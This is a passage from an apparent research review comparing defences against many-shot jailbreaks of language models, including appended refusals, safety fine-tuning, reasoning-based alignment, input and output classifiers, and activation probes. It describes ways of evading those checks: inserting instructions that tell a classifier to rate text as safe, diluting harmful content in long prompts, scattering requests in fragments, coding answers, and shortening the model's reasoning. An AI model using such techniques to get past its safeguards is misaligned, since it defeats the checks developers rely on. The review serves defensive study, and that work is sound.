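The results on harmless tasks suggest that the model usually returns to the user's question. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, and it could not have scored that high if it were answering the wrong question. But a model could return to a mathematics problem and not to a harmful request at the end of a long attack. On Crescendo and X-teaming, SafeEnd's success rates were exactly zero for all four models on both sets of requests, even where the undefended rate was 100%. This means either that the defence works perfectly against these attacks or that many of the replies do not address the request at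 all.

Reading a sample of the replies would settle much of this. Another useful test, which Chen and colleagues did not run, would put the refusal between the last harmful demonstration and the user's question. The refusal would still be near the end of the prompt, but the user's question would come last. If the success rate stayed near 4%, recency would explain the effect. If it rose towards the 42.5% for the middle position, SafeEnd would seem to work mainly by separating the question from the reply.

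The format of the attack may matter too. Chen and colleagues began every harmful question in their demonstrations with "How can I". The question in the added pair begins the same way, so the pair looks like one more demonstration with a different ending. This similarity could make the pair unusually good at breaking the pattern. They don't report whether it works as well against demonstrations in another format.

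### Rates that don't match

The paper's undefended success rates are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main table lists 39.5% at 32 demonstrations, but the text gives 22.0% at 32 and 39.5% at 256. For Llama, the table lists 63.5% at 32 demonstrations, but the text gives that rate as the peak, reached at 64. The table may therefore show each model's highest rate at any number of demonstrations, although its caption specifies 32.

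The comparison with retraining depends on Qwen's undefended attack success rate. MUSE reduced the rate to 14.5%. If it started at 39.5%, MUSE prevented almost two-thirds of the successful attacks, but if it started at 22.0%, MUSE prevented only about a third. SafeEnd's 3.5% would be a large improvement from either starting rate.

SafeEnd seems to remain effective against longer attacks. With 32 to 256 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues report attack success rates of at most 4.2% on Llama and 3.5% on Qwen. These prompts may still have been fairly short. A separate table, which covers a partly different set of models, lists average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, far below the nearly 70,000 tokens of Anil and colleagues' longest attacks.

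### Models with little left to fix

The larger commercial models resisted the plain attack much better than Llama did. On HarmBench, with 32 demonstrations and no defence, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. SafeEnd lowered these rates to 4.5% and 4.2%. In tests with up to 256 demonstrations, the success rate without a defence reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and SafeEnd kept both below 3%.

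The demonstrations may not have caused some of these successes. Chen and colleagues give no rates for the same requests without an attack, but Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 7% of HarmBench requests when asked directly. They used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, 32 demonstrations may have added only a few percentage points to GPT-4o's ordinary failure rate. With SafeEnd, the rates for all four models in the main comparison fell from between 10% and 64% to between 3.5% and 4.5%. The similarity of the final rates is weak evidence that some of the remaining successes come from the judge or the requests rather than the attack.

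GPT-4o's resistance to many-shot prompts did not extend to multi-turn attacks. Crescendo succeeded 46% of the time on HarmBench and 100% on AdvBench, while X-teaming succeeded 89.3% of the time on HarmBench and 96.2% on AdvBench. An operator who tested GPT-4o only with 32 fixed demonstrations would have thought it much safer than it was.

### What each defence costs

Fine-tuning had the largest measured side effects in Chen and colleagues' comparison. MUSE raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 9.0% to 28.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, and from 8.0% to 17.0% on OKTest, another set of harmless questions. With SafeEnd, the rates were 9.2% on XSTest and 8.4% on OKTest. For Qwen, MUSE raised the OKTest rate from 1.6% to 11.6%, while SafeEnd raised it to 3.2%.

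The design of MUSE may explain its over-refusal. Part of its training data consists of innocent-looking questions from the early turns of an attack, and the method rewards more cautious replies to them. A model could easily learn from this to reply too cautiously to innocent questions in general. Yan and colleagues tested the trained models on mathematics, science and conversation, but did not report an over-refusal test.

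Chen and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for MTSA. In the original MTSA paper, Guo and colleagues write that the method increased over-refusal by 5.62%, but their results table shows a better XSTest score after training than before.

Llama's reported scores on general tasks were also lower with both methods. On GSM8K, for example, the score fell from 78.1 to 74.8 with MTSA and to 75.8 with MUSE. These drops may not measure the effect of training, because the baseline scores for Llama-3.1-8B may come from the older Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues' baseline scores on GSM8K, the science test GPQA and the conversation test MT-Bench match, after rounding, those Yan and colleagues published for the older model. Yan and colleagues also found no loss on GSM8K from MUSE.

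Fine-tuning need not cause high over-refusal. Over-refusal fell after Ackerman and Panickssery's training, which included ordinary helpful conversations, though they measured it on a different test.

Adding text to the prompt can have drawbacks. Anil and colleagues left the drawbacks of their warnings for future work, but *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak defences with new experiments on small models, provides some evidence. Over-refusal was 8.0% with no defence, 22.0% with a self-reminder, which is a similar kind of warning, and 7.2% with refusals in the prompt. This was not a many-shot test, and Claude 2.0 might have reacted differently, but a warning that nearly triples needless refusals would be a poor addition to every prompt.

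Safe demonstrations can also worsen a model's answers to harmless prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added eight of them to such prompts for three models that accept images and text, the average score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for the largest model and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the smallest. They therefore recommend adding the demonstrations only when a separate detector finds a moderate risk, leaving apparently harmless prompts unchanged and refusing the most dangerous ones.

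Speed is not much of an obstacle to adding a warning or refusal to the prompt. On a prompt with 64 demonstrations, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds and ten refusals added about 0.3 seconds, though goal prioritisation added 7.5 seconds. Training took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE, but it only has to be done once.

None of these tests includes a translator's long list of sample sentences, the kind of harmless prompt SafeEnd is most likely to interfere with. The model is supposed to continue the pattern in the samples, but SafeEnd would put a refusal at the end of it. If the last example has the most influence, as the position test suggests, the refusal could disrupt the translation. Chen and colleagues found losses of less than one point on two long-document benchmarks, but those benchmarks test whether a model understands a document, not whether it can copy a pattern.

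### Attackers who know about the defence

Chen and colleagues did not test SafeEnd against attacks designed to get around it. X-teaming adapts to the model's replies during a conversation, but it was not designed to defeat an appended refusal. Chen and colleagues list "more adaptive adversaries" as future work in their limitations section. Anil and colleagues also report no attacks designed to overcome their warnings.

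This is a serious gap because SafeEnd uses one fixed text that anyone can read in the paper. An attacker can add that text to trial prompts on an open model and revise the attack until it works. An operator could vary the wording or keep it secret, but would need to show that other wordings work as well. Fine-tuned models need such tests too, since an attacker can search for prompts that defeat their training.

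Prompt defences also depend on who controls the prompt. A company that serves a model through its own website can add a warning to every request and replace it the same day if attackers find a way round it. But anyone who downloads an open model can leave the warning out.

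## Training a model to reason about the request, or a second model to classify it

Developers can use a warning in the prompt to tell a model to consider whether a request is harmful, but the model may still answer without doing so. To make that judgement a separate step, they can train the model to reason about the request before it replies, or fine-tune a second model, a classifier, to check the prompt, the answer or both. Reasoning has worked well against many-shot prompts when the relevant rule was clear. Some classifiers catch nearly every many-shot prompt, while others miss most of the longest ones.

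### Teaching a model the text of its rules

Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good behaviour, from which it must infer the underlying rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the rules directly. Before answering, the model writes a chain of thought in which it examines the prompt, recalls the relevant part of OpenAI's policies and drafts a reply that follows them.

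In the supervised stage of training, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the written rules along with each prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the rest, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a judge model scores each answer against the rules, and the score becomes the reward, according to *deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method needs no human-written reasoning or answers, and that it made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

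Reasoning about the request should help against many-shot prompts. If the model writes that the earlier answers broke a rule, that sentence comes after all the demonstrations and right before the reply, where a refusal worked best in the SafeEnd tests. But the model reads the demonstrations before it starts to reason, so they could influence the reasoning too.

### More reasoning against longer attacks

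Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They varied the attack length and the amount of reasoning they requested. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn the models about them.

Most of the tests used mathematics, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. The researchers told the model to ignore everything inside a marked block, then filled the block with demonstrations of wrong answers. They put a problem in addition, multiplication or more advanced mathematics after the block. The attack succeeded if the model followed the pattern in the demonstrations, which was to answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by seven.

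Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The two models behaved similarly. The multiply-by-seven attack was a partial exception. It failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because that was not enough to copy the pattern. A little more reasoning made the attack succeed more often, and a lot more made it fail again.

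In one published example, the model was given 22 demonstrations that all had the answer 42. Its chain of thought included the option of following the pattern, then the instruction to ignore the block, and it correctly multiplied 66 by 53 to get 3,498.

For each attack the researchers tried, some amount of reasoning was enough to protect the model, but a longer attack might need more. The results therefore do not show that a fixed amount of reasoning protects a model at every prompt length. If longer attacks do need more, extra reasoning would act like a higher intercept rather than a flat slope. The two are hard to tell apart because the researchers measured success rates rather than NLL.

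The mathematics tests also put an unusually clear rule in the same prompt as the attack. In a real many-shot jailbreak, the model has to use rules learned in training and determine whether they apply.

### Where more reasoning did not help

The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. When the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, which earlier work had found to weaken refusals, the rate reached 25% in some settings. More reasoning did not seem to lower that rate.

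Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity. In one of their examples, the model answered a question about how people used to plagiarise academic work with a general overview of common practices. The automatic grader counted the answer as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. More reasoning can't settle whether such an answer is allowed if the rules are unclear.

That explanation is fair, but it leaves little evidence about the requests that matter most. The attack failed so often on the original requests that there was hardly any room for improvement. There was more room on the reworded requests, but their grades were unreliable.

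In a test that was not limited to many-shot prompts, forty people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16, so the benefit did not grow steadily. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

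Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 demonstrations with text designed to do this. The combination cut o1-mini's reasoning and worked better than the plain many-shot attack, while o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer can at least watch for this attack, because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to detect.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. The researchers suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult cases might both take longer and fail more often. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports that very long reasoning can itself weaken refusals.

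Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to follow safety rules under attack. It must be able to separate the parts of its prompt, the rules must exist, and it must know them and be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last requirement. Deliberative alignment helps a model know the rules, but neither method stops it from mistaking an attacker's fake assistant turns for its own.

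### Fine-tuning a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that scores texts for harmfulness, so the judgement doesn't depend on the model under attack. To make one, a developer fine-tunes a language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless until it scores new texts accurately. The developer then picks a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

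In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and had a model generate more attacks, including long ones.

The system uses a trained input classifier to read the prompt and a trained output classifier to read the answer. At each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss adds up the errors of these estimates. This teaches the classifier to recognise harm from a partial answer, so the system can stop the model mid-sentence.

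Classifiers helped much more than ordinary safety training on a sample of prompts from people paid to break the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was probably low because attackers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The comparison didn't include a model with targeted fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether classifiers work better than targeted fine-tuning.

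### Learning a new attack from one example

Developers can retrain a classifier quickly after seeing a new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six types of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts. The classifier was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model that screened prompts for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants from one successful example of each attack. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, then set the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate the same. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% on unseen variants of the attacks. After training on only one example of each attack, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% after training on the full set.

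Those averages cover all six attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking. Llama Guard blocked every plain many-shot prompt, so the researchers added an instruction to each demonstration telling the classifier to rate the text as safe. This got some prompts through because Llama Guard is itself a language model that tends to follow instructions. Even with the change, many-shot prompts never succeeded against GPT-4o, so the researchers left that combination out.

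The "unseen variant" of the many-shot attack differed only in having more demonstrations, whereas the variants of other attacks changed the encoding or the scenario. Adding demonstrations was a limited test of whether training on short attacks protects against long ones, because Llama Guard 2 could process only 8,192 tokens and the researchers removed the middle of any prompt that was too long. Beyond that limit, the classifier would have received much the same input from a longer attack as from a shorter one.

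The experiment shows that a few examples can be enough to teach a classifier about a new trick, such as an instruction to rate a prompt as safe. It provides much less evidence about how the classifier would handle prompts of 50,000 tokens.

### Classifiers that read the whole prompt

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested longer prompts directly. They first hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 versions of open classifiers on the result. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the harmful texts at about 250 words and 25% at about 33,000 words.

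Dilution by harmless text caused most of the decline. When the researchers filled the prompt with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. In six of the classifiers, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the harmless text grew.

A many-shot jailbreak should be much easier to detect than one harmful passage in an encyclopedia, because nearly all of its text is harmful, but this was true for only two of the six classifiers. The table shows the share of 320 many-shot prompts that each classifier caught. "Sharpened attention" means that the researchers narrowed the focus of the attention heads that best pick out harmful text.

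| Classifier | Whole prompt | Sharpened attention | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 80.6% | 90.0% | 100% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 75.6% | 76.6% | 100% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 75.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 31.6% | 100% |

YuFeng-XGuard shows that a many-shot prompt can disrupt a classifier much as it disrupts a chat model. The demonstrations kept the classifier from producing a valid verdict on 88% of the prompts. A product could block every prompt that gets an invalid verdict, which would fix most of these failures but might also block harmless prompts that confuse the classifier.

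Average detection across the six classifiers fell from 93% on the shortest many-shot prompts to 39% on the longest, which had up to 58,000 words. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard together missed only one prompt across all lengths, so the drop came from the others. The 39% average implies that the two Nemotron classifiers and LlamaGuard3, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, caught at most about an eighth of the longest prompts.

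A classifier that reads the whole prompt can have the same problem as the model it protects, but not all do. The two classifiers that succeeded are about the same size as the ones that failed, so size can't explain the difference, though their training or base models might. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune the weaker classifiers on long prompts, which Chen, Wu and Hu did not try.

### Splitting the prompt

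Instead, they split each prompt into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checked each piece separately and flagged the whole prompt if any piece looked harmful. This caught every many-shot prompt. Adding demonstrations can't make the others harder to detect, because the classifier never processes them all together.

The many-shot test contained only attacks, however, so a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. On the tests with passages hidden in Wikipedia text, where some passages were safe, splitting raised the average false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%. Both rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because some of the safe passages came from benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful.

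False alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose a classifier checks a prompt in 256-word pieces and wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A prompt of 33,000 words contains 128 pieces, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^128, or about 12%. For a million-token prompt of 750,000 words, it is about 95%. Mistakes in the same document are rarely independent, so the real figures might be lower, but a long context window still calls for a very accurate classifier.

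Splitting a prompt into pieces also removes context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request across a long text in fragments that each look innocent. A classifier that checks one piece at a time could easily miss these attacks, even if it catches every ordinary many-shot prompt.

### Judging only the answer

An output classifier that never reads the prompt avoids both dilution by the prompt and direct manipulation by its demonstrations. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

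P(harmful answer gets through) = P(model complies | n demonstrations) · P(classifier misses the answer)

A harmful answer gets through only if the model complies and the classifier misses it. Demonstrations make the model more likely to comply, but if they don't change the classifier's miss rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer can't exceed that rate, however long the prompt is. The classifier sets this limit without changing the slope of the model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) curve. For example, Claude 2.0 complied with 73% of deception requests after 205 demonstrations. A classifier that missed 5% of harmful answers would have let through answers to fewer than 4% of those requests, or 5% if the model had always complied.

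Sharma and colleagues say that their output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, which fits this reasoning. They also report that none of the successful attacks in their main test used many-shot jailbreaking, though about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the system. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the most successful participants found it easier to exploit the automatic grading, for instance by writing vaguer questions or eliciting very long answers. They therefore had less reason to perfect a many-shot attack.

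The assumption that the miss rate stays the same is weak, because a prompt can teach a model to write its answer in coded language, which a classifier may not understand without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks worked against the earlier system. Disguising an answer usually makes the model less capable, which limits the harm. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

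Some answers also have no meaning without the question. A "yes" in Anthropic's personality tests is harmful or harmless depending on what the model is agreeing to. Ignoring the prompt also doesn't help if the answer is long. In the *LongGuard* tests of answers, detection fell from 84% to 34% as the harmful part shrank from more than half of the text to less than 0.5%.

An intermediate option is to show the classifier the final question and the answer, but not the demonstrations. This would work for the personality questions and would keep the input short. It would be hard to do reliably when the attacker puts a fake conversation inside one user message, because the system would first have to find where the final question begins.

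### The cost of checking the prompt and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the prompt and answer together as the model generates the answer. To reduce computation, they then ran a lighter check on all traffic and the full classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

The table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

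| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The differences in cost are large and convincing, but those in robustness are less certain because the four systems had only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious jailbreaks. With so few, chance could explain the last system's apparent advantage.

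False refusals fell sharply after Anthropic's first prototype, which people spent thousands of hours attacking and which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for Anthropic's latest system. The refusal rates are averages over all traffic, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions.

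Most of the reduction in computation comes from the probe, a formula applied to the protected model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges on to the classifier.

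Many-shot prompts could be a particular problem for a probe. In earlier experiments on Llama and Qwen, harmful demonstrations moved a request's activations towards those of harmless prompts. A probe that reads these activations might therefore give the request a lower harm score as the model becomes more likely to comply. Anthropic's probe has some protection because it reads every layer and keeps scoring as the model writes its answer. But the researchers truncated the conversations in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

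These systems also cover far fewer subjects than safety fine-tuning does. Anthropic trained them to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a many-shot prompt that elicits insults or discrimination. A company could train classifiers for more subjects, but each would add more false refusals.

Developers publish the results of safety tests on new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists long-context reasoning among the model's strengths and covers new, harder tests of its safeguards. An overall jailbreak score is not very informative about many-shot attacks, because a test with only short prompts can miss the problem, as it would have with Claude 2.0. It would be more useful to report attack success rates at several prompt lengths, up to the full context window, with the classifiers on and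 off.
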